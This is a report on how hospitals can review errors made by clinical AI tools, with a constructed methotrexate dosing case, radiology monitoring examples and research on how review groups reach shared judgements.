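Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a version of the conference for AI. They argue that hospitals cannot simply copy the surgical version, because AI tools change from one version to the next, often belong to an outside seller, and may be hard to test again after the event. Their process has five steps:

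1. **Detection.** Someone notices an error, a near miss or an unsafe way of working through a clinician's report, a safety report, a chart review, an audit or routine monitoring. The event qualifies even if the AI's part in it is uncertain, as long as it is plausible.
2. **Intake.** The person who noticed it fills in a short form in clinical terms.
3. **Preserving evidence.** The hospital saves the input, the output, the tool's version, what the screen showed, and any logs.
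4. **Joint review.** A standing group of clinicians, informatics staff, patient safety staff and managers, with a pharmacist or specialist where needed, reconstructs the event and classifies it.
5. **Tracked correction.** The group assigns each correction to an owner, with a deadline and a plan for checking whether it worked.

A hospital should start the third step as soon as a report arrives, because a seller may replace the model or delete the logs while staff are still completing the form. An AI flag in the safety report could start this step automatically.

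The proposal covers tools that clinicians and care teams use, including consumer chatbots that the hospital never approved. If a physician asks such a chatbot about a patient and gets a bad answer, the group also examines why the hospital had no approved tool, logs or rules. The proposal does not cover patients' own use of chatbots outside the health system.

Mui and colleagues want the group to be independent of the people who develop the tools or deal with their sellers, and to report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee. It also needs the authority to assign corrections to clinical departments, informatics staff and sellers. Independence will be difficult in the small health systems described earlier, where one to three people may handle all AI governance.

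### What front-line staff record and what investigators add

Under the proposal, front-line staff fill in 12 fields and investigators fill in another ten, so staff do not have to carry out a technical investigation. The table groups the main fields by subject.

| Subject | Front-line staff record | Investigators add |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Its name, if known | Its owner, verified version, settings and built-in instructions |
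| Its use | The setting, the user's role and the clinical situation | The approved use, the actual use, and whether the tool was approved, on trial or neither |
| The input | The question or data that went into the tool | Where the data came from, and whether any were missing, outdated or contradictory |
| The output | What the tool produced, what a safe output would have been, and what was wrong | Whether logs of inputs, outputs and user actions exist |
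| The harm | What happened or could have happened, with supporting literature | Whether monitoring should have caught the event, and why it did not |
| The remedy | Nothing | Whether the hospital can fix the problem itself or needs the seller |

Mui and colleagues say the minimum facts to collect include what action staff took, but the front-line form has no field for it. A hospital that adopts the form should add one, because without it reviewers cannot tell whether a physician followed a wrong recommendation or spotted it and called the pharmacy.

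### The methotrexate case from start to finish

The proposal's first worked example is about methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. Taking it every day can damage the bone marrow and liver and may be fatal.

In this constructed case, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees a new primary care physician. Records from her former rheumatology clinic list methotrexate 10 mg and folic acid 1 mg but not how often she takes them. She asks for a refill of methotrexate 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. Her blood count and liver tests are normal. The physician enters these details into an AI assistant, which the paper identifies as Claude Opus 4.7.

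The assistant advised refilling methotrexate at 10 mg daily, continuing routine monitoring and repeating the blood tests in six weeks. If 10 mg was her weekly dose, she would take seven times too much, or 420 mg instead of 60 mg by the time of the blood tests. A safe answer would have identified daily dosing as a dangerous error, told the physician to verify the schedule before refilling the prescription, and warned of possible poisoning.

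Mui and colleagues classify every event in four parts, so that reviewers can compare it with others.

| Part | Meaning | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed a weakness | Incomplete medication history, and a pill bottle with a daily dose |
| Mechanism | The process that produced the risk | The tool relied on the wrong label and did not recognize a well-known hazard |
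| Clinical pathway | The effect on care | An inappropriate drug recommendation that could cause severe harm if the physician accepted it |
| Corrective action | The remedy | A fixed check on methotrexate frequency, verification of the medication list, a warning when outside records on high-risk drugs are incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar refills |

The five corrections differ in strength. A fixed rule in the ordering software that stops any daily methotrexate order for arthritis would catch the error whether it came from the AI, the pill bottle or the physician's own typing. The warning about incomplete records could appear for so many new patients that physicians stop reading it, as surgical nurses did with the sepsis alert. Pharmacist review depends on having enough pharmacists. Monitoring does not prevent errors by itself, but it would show whether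 the other corrections work.

Rewording the model's instructions would probably do little to correct the error, because the instructions in the test already required the model to name any missing information that affected its recommendation. The clinic's records had no dosing schedule, and the model's answer did not mention this.

### What four reviewers might notice

The paper does not describe a meeting about this case, so the following discussion is invented to illustrate what different professions could contribute.

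The pharmacist would start with the pill bottle. A pharmacy printed the label, so the error existed before anyone consulted the AI, and other patients may have bottles with the same mistake. The dispensing date and the number of tablets would show whether the woman could have been taking one every day. The pharmacist might also suspect that someone had copied the schedule from the folic acid, which many patients take daily.

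The rheumatologist would recognize 10 mg as an ordinary weekly dose. She would also wonder about the normal blood count, since months of daily methotrexate would probably have lowered it. Perhaps the patient had been taking the tablets weekly despite the label, or had just started the bottle. The primary care physician may have seen the same normal results as a reason to continue.

He would describe the appointment, in which a new patient made a confident request and had a printed label to support it. He could tell the group whether he took the AI's answer as a second opinion or as confirmation of what he already believed, and whether, without the tool, he would have phoned the old clinic.

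The informatics specialist would check whether the old clinic had never recorded the schedule or whether the transfer between record systems had deleted it. A faulty transfer would put every patient from that clinic at risk, whatever drugs they take. She would also have to build the fixed rule. The pharmacist could warn her that it needs an exception, because some cancer treatments use methotrexate on consecutive days. If she and the physician met without the other two, they might correct the software and never contact the pharmacy that printed the label.

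### Attributing an error to the tool, the user and the workflow

Mui and colleagues call their approach tool-in-loop attribution. Reviewers trace the event from the patient's situation and the input, through the output, its display on the screen and the user's interpretation, to the action taken, and identify where risk arose or increased. They don't try to decide whether the AI or the clinician was at fault, and they blame nobody, but they hold people responsible for the corrections.

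Reviewers should also ask what would probably have happened without the tool, a question neither form includes. The physician might have copied the dose from the pill bottle unaided. In that case, withdrawing the AI assistant would not prevent the next methotrexate error.

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in an emergency department whose AI tool moves abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding in the skull had a scan, but the tool was not designed for children and did not move it up. The radiographer who took the scan saw the abnormality but told nobody because she assumed the tool would flag it. The radiologist found the scan several hours later.

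In the four-part classification, the trigger was a child's scan on a list shared with adults. The mechanism was the tool's limits together with the radiographer's mistaken belief about them, and the effect on care was a delayed diagnosis. For the correction, the department kept the tool for adults and set its reporting system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list. This works even if the next radiographer makes the same assumption.

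### How well the framework has been tested

Two reviewers applied the four-part classification to the methotrexate case and four others. The other cases involved an antibiotic that interacts with the blood thinner warfarin, a child's antibiotic without a weight-based dose, a contraceptive pill for a woman with a previous blood clot, and an operation on a patient taking long-term steroids. The reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, four for each case.

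This result does not show that independent reviewers would agree. The two raters, Mui and Basu, are among the paper's four authors and helped design the method. Each constructed case has an obvious fault and a known safe answer, which real events often lack. The paper does not explain when two written descriptions of a mechanism count as the same.

The 20 agreements may also amount to only five independent observations, because a case that is easy to classify in one respect is probably easy in the others. Agreement on all five is statistically compatible with reviewers disagreeing on as many as 45% of similar cases.

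The test also left out most of what tool-in-loop attribution is meant to examine. Each case contains a question and an answer but doesn't record what the physician did next or who caught the error. The raters could therefore classify the tool's mistakes but had almost no information about the user or the workflow. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively, and call for studies of whether it leads to faster responses and fewer repeated failures.

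### What ordinary M&M conferences achieve

Since there are no results for AI reviews, the best available evidence comes from ordinary M&M conferences. François, Prate and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, followed 59 of them at three French university hospitals for a year. The conferences in 42 departments led to 282 planned improvements, and the researchers found none from the other 17 conferences.

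Departments carried out 76% of the improvements at least partly, although they had named a person in charge for only 53% and set a timeline for only 34%. They evaluated the effect of 26%, about half of those only informally. At these rates, a hospital would at least partly carry out about four of the five methotrexate corrections and evaluate one. An AI review could do better on evaluation, because analysts can easily count daily methotrexate orders before and after the new rule.

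The conferences that did best on planning, completing and evaluating improvements tended to present cases in a standard format with slides and to record their decisions. The link with recording decisions is partly a product of the study's method, because the researchers found improvements by reading the conferences' records. Slides may also just be a sign of a well-organized department.

Follow-up may be weaker elsewhere. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* cites a survey of US internal medicine training programmes in which only half had a process for following up errors identified at their conferences. De Vos and colleagues quote another group's description of the usual pattern as "rinse and repeat", in which participants discuss a case, note the lessons and move on to the next. They suggest attaching a committee to the conference to carry out its plans.

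Evidence on whether the conferences improve patients' health is mixed. According to François and colleagues, a few studies at single hospitals found fewer cardiac arrests or cases of pneumonia among ventilated patients, while others found no improvement, probably because the events they counted were rare. De Vos and colleagues conclude that there is no definitive proof that the conferences work. Complication rates depend on many other things, so researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of a monthly meeting.

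Participants are much more positive. In *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a survey of 698 participants in France, 91% were satisfied with how their conference was run. At Mayo Clinic, 85% of survey respondents said a conference had improved their ability to prevent or handle similar cases. These answers suggest people will keep attending but do not show that patients are safer.

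Thorough reviews also take a lot of time. François and colleagues cite an estimate of 35 hours to investigate one case, and only three of their 59 conferences used a structured method to find causes. A hospital therefore cannot fully review every AI error, and most should go through the shorter procedures described in the previous section.

### Missing logs, changed versions and answers that do not recur

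In a real methotrexate case, the hospital might not have kept the physician's question or the AI's answer. Mui and colleagues say the review should still go ahead, using the clinical record. The reviewers should list the missing records as a limitation and, where it matters, treat the gap as a weakness the hospital has to correct. For example, they could require the seller to keep logs for a year.

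This reply is convincing for corrections that work whatever the cause, such as the fixed rule on methotrexate, but less convincing for identifying the mechanism of the error. If the tool's answer is not on file, reviewers cannot know whether the tool recommended the wrong dose or the physician misread a correct one. They should then record the mechanism as unknown, so that the hospital does not include guesses when it later counts its most common mechanisms.

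Reviewers may also need to know the software versions of the systems that supply the AI tool's data. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where an AI tool suddenly flagged nearly half of all mammograms, three times its earlier rate. The cause was a routine upgrade of the mammography system, which had changed the contrast and processing of the images. The rate returned to an acceptable level after staff set a new threshold for the upgraded system. The investigators' form covers the version of the AI tool but has no specific field for the systems that supply its data.

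Repeating the question is only a partial test, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If informatics staff enter the methotrexate question 20 times and the error never appears, the tool could still make the error in up to about 14% of attempts. If the seller has replaced the model since the error occurred, the staff are testing a different tool from the one the physician used.

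### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewers who discuss only the most striking errors may misjudge a tool. Mui and colleagues concede that their process favours cases in which a clinician noticed that AI was involved. Ordinary conferences also favour cases with serious outcomes. Of the 766 cases in the French study, 352 were deaths, 405 complications and only nine near misses. A hospital that adds AI cases to an existing conference will therefore have to reserve time for near misses.

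Random selection avoids this bias but yields few lessons. Radiologists learned this from scored peer review, in which a colleague rereads a scan and rates the original report from 1 (no discrepancy) to 4 (major discrepancy). *CAR Peer Learning Guide* (Torres, Costa and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which reviewers found no significant or major discrepancies among 1,690 randomly selected cases, but found 130 among 190 cases chosen in other ways. The department learned more from the 190 cases but could not use them to estimate how often its radiologists made mistakes.

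A compromise is to sample randomly from patients in whom errors are more likely. *Using LLMs to identify opportunities to improve diagnostic processes* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a team there that samples ten cases a month from patients who died, moved to intensive care or needed an emergency response team. Two physicians review each case, and the team has found diagnostic errors in 12% of these patients. For an AI tool, reviewers could sample from drafts that physicians heavily rewrote or from sepsis cases that triggered no alert.

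The UCSF team also proposes having a language model draft the reviews, because reviewing a case can take up to 45 minutes. Mui and colleagues accept AI help with sorting and coding cases but leave the final classification and corrections to people. Using a model to review an AI tool adds the risk that both make the same mistake. A model that does not recognize daily methotrexate as dangerous would probably not list it as the cause of an error.

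Reviewers can also look at cases that went well. De Vos and colleagues report that surgical teams at their hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands, now discuss every patient discharged in the past week, so they see how often care succeeds as well as how it fails. A radiology team described in SIIM's *Effective Strategies for Post Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology* asks for feedback on correct AI findings too, especially those a radiologist might have missed. Reviewing successes helps keep a hospital from withdrawing a useful tool because of one memorable error.

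### Where radiologists already discuss AI errors

Hospitals do not appear to have published a series of AI morbidity and mortality reviews. The closest established practice is peer learning in radiology, in which radiologists submit instructive cases and discuss them without scores or names. Torres and colleagues explain that it arose from dissatisfaction with scored peer review. In one survey, only about 20% of radiologists felt that scored review had changed how they practised. In their guide, Torres and colleagues recommend including near misses and good calls, and they warn of hindsight bias, since an abnormality is easier to see on an old scan once reviewers know the diagnosis.

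Studies of the change to peer learning report more engagement and more opportunities to learn. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Peer Learning a Cultural Shift*, one group also reports more projects to improve its practice. These are benefits for radiologists and their departments, and researchers would have to measure diagnostic errors separately to know whether patients benefit.

RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* reports that 97% of hospitals in the United Kingdom hold radiology events and learning meetings. In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists advised departments to discuss AI errors at these meetings, so most hospitals would not need to set up a new one. There are no figures yet on how many departments follow this advice.

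For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Some described a process in which users flag cases where they disagree with the AI and then discuss them with an AI committee or the seller. The radiologists also said that they lacked time for this work and that colleagues recorded errors inconsistently. Most of their AI projects had not yet gone fully live, so the interviews describe early practice.

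Mayo Clinic's radiology department has a fuller procedure for the 17 algorithms it developed itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) explains that staff who find an error submit a ticket, IT staff investigate the cause, and the person who reported the error hears when IT has resolved it. A steering committee requires a yearly review of every algorithm, with feedback from users.

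Two of the problems the department found had little to do with the algorithms. A new user had been clicking on results from the wrong algorithm, which could have added unneeded information to patients' records, so the team improved its training material. Another algorithm, which traces nerve pathways in brain scans, suddenly stopped running. The team asked the technologists who operate the scanners and learned that the description attached to the scans had changed, so the routing software no longer sent the scans to the algorithm. Radiologists meeting on their own could have examined the algorithm for a long time without finding the cause.

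## How a group of reviewers reaches a shared judgement

Mayo Clinic's radiology team needed its technologists' knowledge to find out why an algorithm had stopped running. A review body brings such people together before a problem arises. But the one person who knows an important fact may not mention it at the meeting, and the others may not change their minds if she does. Discussion improves a judgement when it adds information or corrects a mistake. If reviewers who have seen the same evidence simply move towards each other's views, they agree more without becoming more accurate.

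### What independent judgements add

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether the sepsis alert is safe for a surgical ward. Each of them is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If they judge independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If five reviewers each judge an AI tool correctly 70% of the time, and do so independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. This figure is the combined probability of the ten ways in which exactly three reviewers can be right, the five ways in which exactly four can be, and the one way in which all five can be. The gain over a single reviewer quickly disappears if reviewers copy each other.

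| How the five reviewers vote | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All five judge independently | 84% |
| One copies a colleague, the other three judge independently | 78% |
| Two copy the same colleague, the other two judge independently | 70% |
| Four copy the fifth | 70% |

Two followers are enough to cancel the gain, because they and the colleague they follow already hold three of the five votes.

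The calculation assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and that all votes count equally. It also assumes that each reviewer is right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right even less often, 32% of the time.

The last assumption, that reviewers' errors are independent, can fail even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each of the five reviewers is right 90% of the time on six questions out of ten and 40% of the time on the other four. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority is now right only 72% of the time, because it is almost always right on the easy questions but usually wrong on the misleading ones.

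*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy groups lose when their members make the same errors. Medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans and then classified 30 scans as benign or malignant. The 84 trainees who had no help from AI were right 67.8% of the time. The researchers then simulated groups of three by combining the trainees' answers and taking the majority. These groups were right 70.5% of the time. They would have been right 75.6% of the time if the trainees' errors had been independent, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the expected gain.

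Trainees who saw an AI tool's predictions while they classified the scans did better, scoring 75.5% individually and 82.6% in groups of three. They also came closer to the 84.9% expected if their errors were independent. This is surprising because people who consult the same adviser might be expected to make the same mistakes. It happened perhaps partly because the trainees rejected the tool's wrong classifications about two-thirds of the time. People in the automation bias experiments described earlier were much more willing to accept wrong advice, and reviewers who relied on the same tool in that way could easily share its errors.

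### When the best member should decide

In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) studied when a group of doctors outperforms its best member. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, and combined them either by taking the majority diagnosis or by adopting the most confident doctor's. Groups outperformed their best member only if the doctors' accuracy was similar, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*.

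If three independent reviewers are right 75%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority vote is right just over 80% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. But if they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, and the group would do better to follow the first reviewer. When one member can answer a question far better than the others, a review body should therefore ask that member instead of voting. For example, it should ask the laboratory to check whether its results reach the sepsis alert in time.

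The size of the required majority also affects a group's judgement. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) applied several voting rules to radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. One was a quorum rule, under which a clinic recalls a patient for more tests if at least a set number of radiologists recommend it. Under every rule they tested, groups found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

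Michigan Medicine's committee requires every voting member present to agree, which is the strictest possible rule. Under this rule, six independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would approve fewer than one in 1,000 bad tools but only 12% of good ones. Real members talk before they vote, so they will approve more of both. The rule also puts pressure on the last doubter to give in, and if she does, her vote no longer reflects what she thinks.

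### Combining answers to open questions

Reviewers often have to find the cause of an AI error, and there may be dozens of candidates, as in medical diagnosis. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians solve written cases. They combined physicians' independent lists of possible diagnoses into a single weighted list for each group. Merged lists from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual lists, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also did better than individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own field.

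Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, added language models to such groups. They took 40,762 lists of physicians' diagnoses for 2,133 written cases from the same platform and asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. A diagnosis scored one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. They then weighted these points by each source's past accuracy.

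Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different errors. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Individual physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and a model supplied it in 31% to 51% of those. The advantage of mixed groups was clearest for questions with many possible answers, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

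These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses, which would change how much people and models each contribute. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the measured improvement as an upper limit for clinical practice.

They also found that language models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. A language model is therefore probably a less independent reviewer of an AI scribe's notes than a physician is.

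*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human's and the AI's judgements separately and combining them afterwards, instead of showing people the AI's advice. One way to do this is a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person gives an opinion only if the first person and the AI disagree. By this reasoning, a reviewer who wants a language model's view of an error should write down her own view first.

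### When discussion produces only agreement

In all the studies above, the participants judged alone and the researchers combined their answers. Hospitals more often let reviewers talk until they agree. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers tested whether such discussion makes judgements of hospital care more reliable. Thirteen board-certified physicians completed 741 reviews of the records of 95 patients who had suffered serious adverse events in hospital, such as kidney failure or digoxin poisoning. Each physician first rated independently how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care had been. The physicians then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

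The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They compared each physician with their partner and with physicians from other pairs.

| Judgement | Who is compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the event | Partners | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the event | Physicians from different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
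| Overall quality of care | Partners | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care | Physicians from different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Paired physicians agreed much more with their partners after discussing a record, but they differed from physicians in other pairs nearly as much as before. The researchers called the improvement illusory. Another pair given the same record might have agreed just as firmly on a different rating. Partners' ratings were also closer than those of physicians from different pairs before any discussion of the record, which suggests that partners had adopted each other's standards in earlier cases. A review body whose members have met every month for two years could develop its own standard in the same way.

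Averaging separate ratings works better. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has the following reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the question of whether care caused the event, r was 0.36 before discussion, so the average of two independent ratings would have a reliability of 0.53. A similar calculation for two partners who have discussed the record, adjusted because their ratings are more alike, gives about 0.47. On these figures, two reviewers reach a slightly more repeatable result if they don't discuss the record. For overall quality, where r was only 0.14, averaging the ratings of nine independent reviewers would raise the reliability to 0.59. A repeatable judgement can still be wrong if all the reviewers share a mistaken belief.

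Studies of scientific peer review have found the same pattern. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites several in which discussion increased agreement within groups of reviewers but not between groups that discussed the same submission separately, where agreement often fell. Discussion may also change few decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it changes whether a research proposal is funded in only 10% to 13% of cases.

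Other research is more favourable to discussion. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* reports that discussion raised agreement from 45% to 88% among raters classifying the content of published studies, and attributes the rise to corrected mistakes and misreadings. This is agreement among people who had talked to each other, which also rose steeply among the paired physicians. But the raters could settle many disputes by checking the text, whereas physicians who disagree about the quality of care often have nothing so definite to consult.

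In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers independently rated the strength of studies of COVID-19 policies and then agreed on a joint rating. The joint rating equalled the lowest individual rating in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six. The researchers conclude that discussion helps to identify problems, which is plausible because a reviewer who has spotted a flaw can easily show it to the others. But the results could look the same if the harshest reviewer usually prevailed.

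Reviewers of an AI tool can judge a comment by whether it gives them something to check. For example, an analyst improves the group's judgement by pointing out that the sepsis alert's trial left out patients without a blood count. If a senior physician says that the alert has always seemed sound to him, he only makes the group more likely to agree.

### Facts that only one member knows

The best reason to meet is that each department knows something the others do not, but groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was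 the best choice.

In one version of the experiment, every member read all the information. In another, the researchers distributed it so that each member saw two of A's eight strengths and all four of its weaknesses. For B, each member saw all four strengths and one of the four weaknesses. Together the four students held the complete profiles and could have worked out that A was better, but each had good reason to prefer B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

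Groups of students with full information about the candidates chose candidate A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Groups with divided information tended to choose the candidate most of their members had preferred beforehand. The researchers tested what the students remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion, and found that talking tended to preserve their distorted view.

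Groups tend to discuss facts that all members know more than facts that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability, since a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a group of five has an 83% chance of hearing a fact that all of them know, but a 30% chance of hearing a fact that only one of them knows. Members also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already favour.

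A review of the sepsis alert could easily become a hidden profile. Suppose all five reviewers know three points in its favour for the surgical ward: the seller's figures are good, the emergency department likes it, and it once caught a case everybody remembers. Each reviewer also knows a different point against it.

- The surgical nurse knows that nobody has time to check alerts at night.
- The laboratory manager knows that the ward's blood samples arrive late.
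- The pharmacist has seen patients receive antibiotics they did not need after false alerts.
- The data analyst knows that the trial included only four surgical patients with sepsis.
- The IT specialist knows that the seller plans to replace the model next month.

Suppose each reviewer knows the same three reasons to approve a tool and one reason against it, but the reasons against differ, so the group has five in total. If the reviewers voted at the start of the meeting, they would probably make the wrong decision by unanimously approving the tool.

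Medical teams can also neglect information that only one member has. *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment with 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Each member of a team watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some information appeared in all three versions and some in only one. The teams then discussed two cases. They mentioned the shared information significantly more often than the unshared information, and they gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the correct diagnosis depended on information from a single tape. The teams were formed for the experiment and their members differed in rank, so established colleagues of equal standing might do better.

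The effect has been found in more than a few laboratories. A later meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years drew attention to how much of the available information a group covers. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their choice depended on how much unshared information they discussed and was not affected by the time they spent on what everybody knew.

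Groups can choose wrongly even when their members want to get the answer right. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best candidate, but the groups found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. The researchers' analysis suggests that participants did not remember enough of what they had read, so reviewers should have the evidence in front of them during the meeting.

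Sharing all the facts may not change reviewers' minds. People judge new information more favourably if it fits what they already prefer, and one pair of experiments suggests that this bias would lead almost half of groups to miss the best option even after sharing everything. Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. A review body that needs the surgical ward's cooperation afterwards may prefer to ask for facts instead of assigning somebody to object.

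### A meeting procedure

These findings suggest a procedure in six steps, illustrated here with the sepsis alert.

1. **Evidence sent ahead.** A week before the meeting, every reviewer receives the same file. It contains the trial results for each department, the reports with an AI flag and the findings of any AI morbidity and mortality review. Each department adds a few lines about what it has seen on its own wards.
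2. **First private rating.** Each reviewer rates the alert separately for the emergency department and for the surgical wards, and gives a reason. Nobody sees the others' ratings yet.
3. **What only one department has seen.** The chair shows how the ratings are spread, without names. Before anyone argues for a decision, each department in turn states the facts that the others are unlikely to know.
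4. **Discussion.** The reviewers concentrate on the points where their ratings differ most. They settle factual questions by looking at the records, and they list the ones they cannot settle as matters for further testing.
5. **Second private rating.** Each reviewer rates both uses again without having to match the others.
6. **Recording dissent.** The chair reports the final ratings and the decision, together with the reasons of anyone who disagrees.

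In the third step, someone must ask the surgical nurse about the night shift, so the group no longer depends on her raising it herself. The private ratings in the second and fifth steps keep reviewers from copying the first speaker, and comparing the two rounds shows what the discussion changed. If several ratings fall after the analyst explains that the trial included only four surgical patients with sepsis, the group can identify the reason for the change. If all the ratings move toward the chair's opinion without any new facts, the chair should be suspicious of the agreement.

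In this procedure, a reviewer who rates the alert before hearing from the other departments may become attached to that rating and discount what she hears later. The lines each department writes in the first step reduce this risk because they show all the reviewers most of the facts that only some of them knew before anyone gives a rating. In the third step, the reviewers explain these facts and add any that nobody wrote down.

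Reviewers also need training on a few old cases so they use the scale the same way. If one person gives a 4 to any tool with a known fault and another gives a 7 to any tool that does more good than harm, their ratings will differ even when they agree about the tool.

### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

The two rounds of private ratings resemble the appropriateness method, an established way to judge medical procedures. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to find out whether physicians were using procedures too often or too rarely. Trials rarely cover every type of patient, so the researchers combined published evidence with the judgement of an expert panel, typically with nine members.

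The organizers first review the literature and write a list of specific situations, for example a certain operation for a patient of a certain age with certain symptoms. Each panel member independently rates every situation from 1 to 9. The panel then meets, and each member receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the anonymous distribution of the others' ratings. The members discuss the situations and rate them again. Nobody presses them to agree, because the organizers want to know where experts still differ after the discussion.

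A rating of 9 means that the expected benefit to the patient clearly outweighs the expected harm, and a rating of 1 means the reverse. For an AI alert, the benefits would include earlier treatment, and the harms would include unnecessary antibiotics and the time that false alerts take from other patients. Reviewers do not consider cost in their ratings, so the price of the software would be a separate question for the hospital's managers.

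The organizers classify each situation by the median rating (the middle value when the ratings are sorted) and by whether the panel disagrees. A panel of nine counts as disagreeing when at least three members rate the situation from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | Median from 7 to 9, without disagreement |
| Uncertain | Median from 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement |
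| Inappropriate | Median from 1 to 3, without disagreement |

### Nine ratings for two departments

Suppose nine reviewers rate the sepsis alert for both departments after their discussion.

| | Emergency department | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in order | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8 |
| Median (fifth rating) | 7 | 3 |
| Ratings from 1 to 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Ratings from 7 to 9 | 8 | 3 |
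| Disagreement | No | Yes |
| Result | Appropriate | Uncertain |

The review body can approve the alert for the emergency department. For the surgical wards, the median rating of 3 would by itself make the alert inappropriate, but three reviewers rated it 7 or 8, so the result is "uncertain". The average surgical rating, 4.6, would be misleading because it suggests that all nine reviewers had moderate views, when only one gave a rating between 4 and 6.

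The reviewers should next look at who gave which ratings. If the 7 and the two 8s all came from emergency physicians and the five lowest ratings from surgical ward staff, the two groups may have different patients in mind, or the emergency physicians may not have taken the night staffing seriously. If each department is split, the evidence is probably ambiguous. In either case the hospital still has to decide what to do with the alert on the wards now. An uncertain result would be a good reason to keep it in its silent trial there and collect the data that would settle the dispute.

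A one-point change in a single rating can change the classification. If the surgical reviewer had given a 6 instead of a 7, only two ratings would be in the 7–9 range. There would then be no disagreement, and the result would change from "uncertain" to "inappropriate". Reviewers should therefore see all the ratings as well as the label.

The absence of disagreement is also weak evidence of agreement. If nine people chose their ratings at random, the rule would detect disagreement only about 32% of the time and would label the use appropriate about 11% of the time. The method has a stricter test of agreement, which allows at most two of the nine ratings to lie outside the range that contains the median. A hospital could require high-risk uses to pass this test before approval. Random ratings would then lead to approval less than 1% of the time, and the emergency department's ratings would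 still pass, since only the 6 lies outside the range from 7 to 9.

### The cost in time

All of this evidence comes from other kinds of judgement, such as diagnosing cancer, rating hospital care and choosing a candidate. No trial appears to have compared this procedure with an ordinary committee meeting for reviewing AI tools. A hospital system could run one by having two groups review the same tools, one using each format, and checking later which group's decisions had turned out better on the wards.

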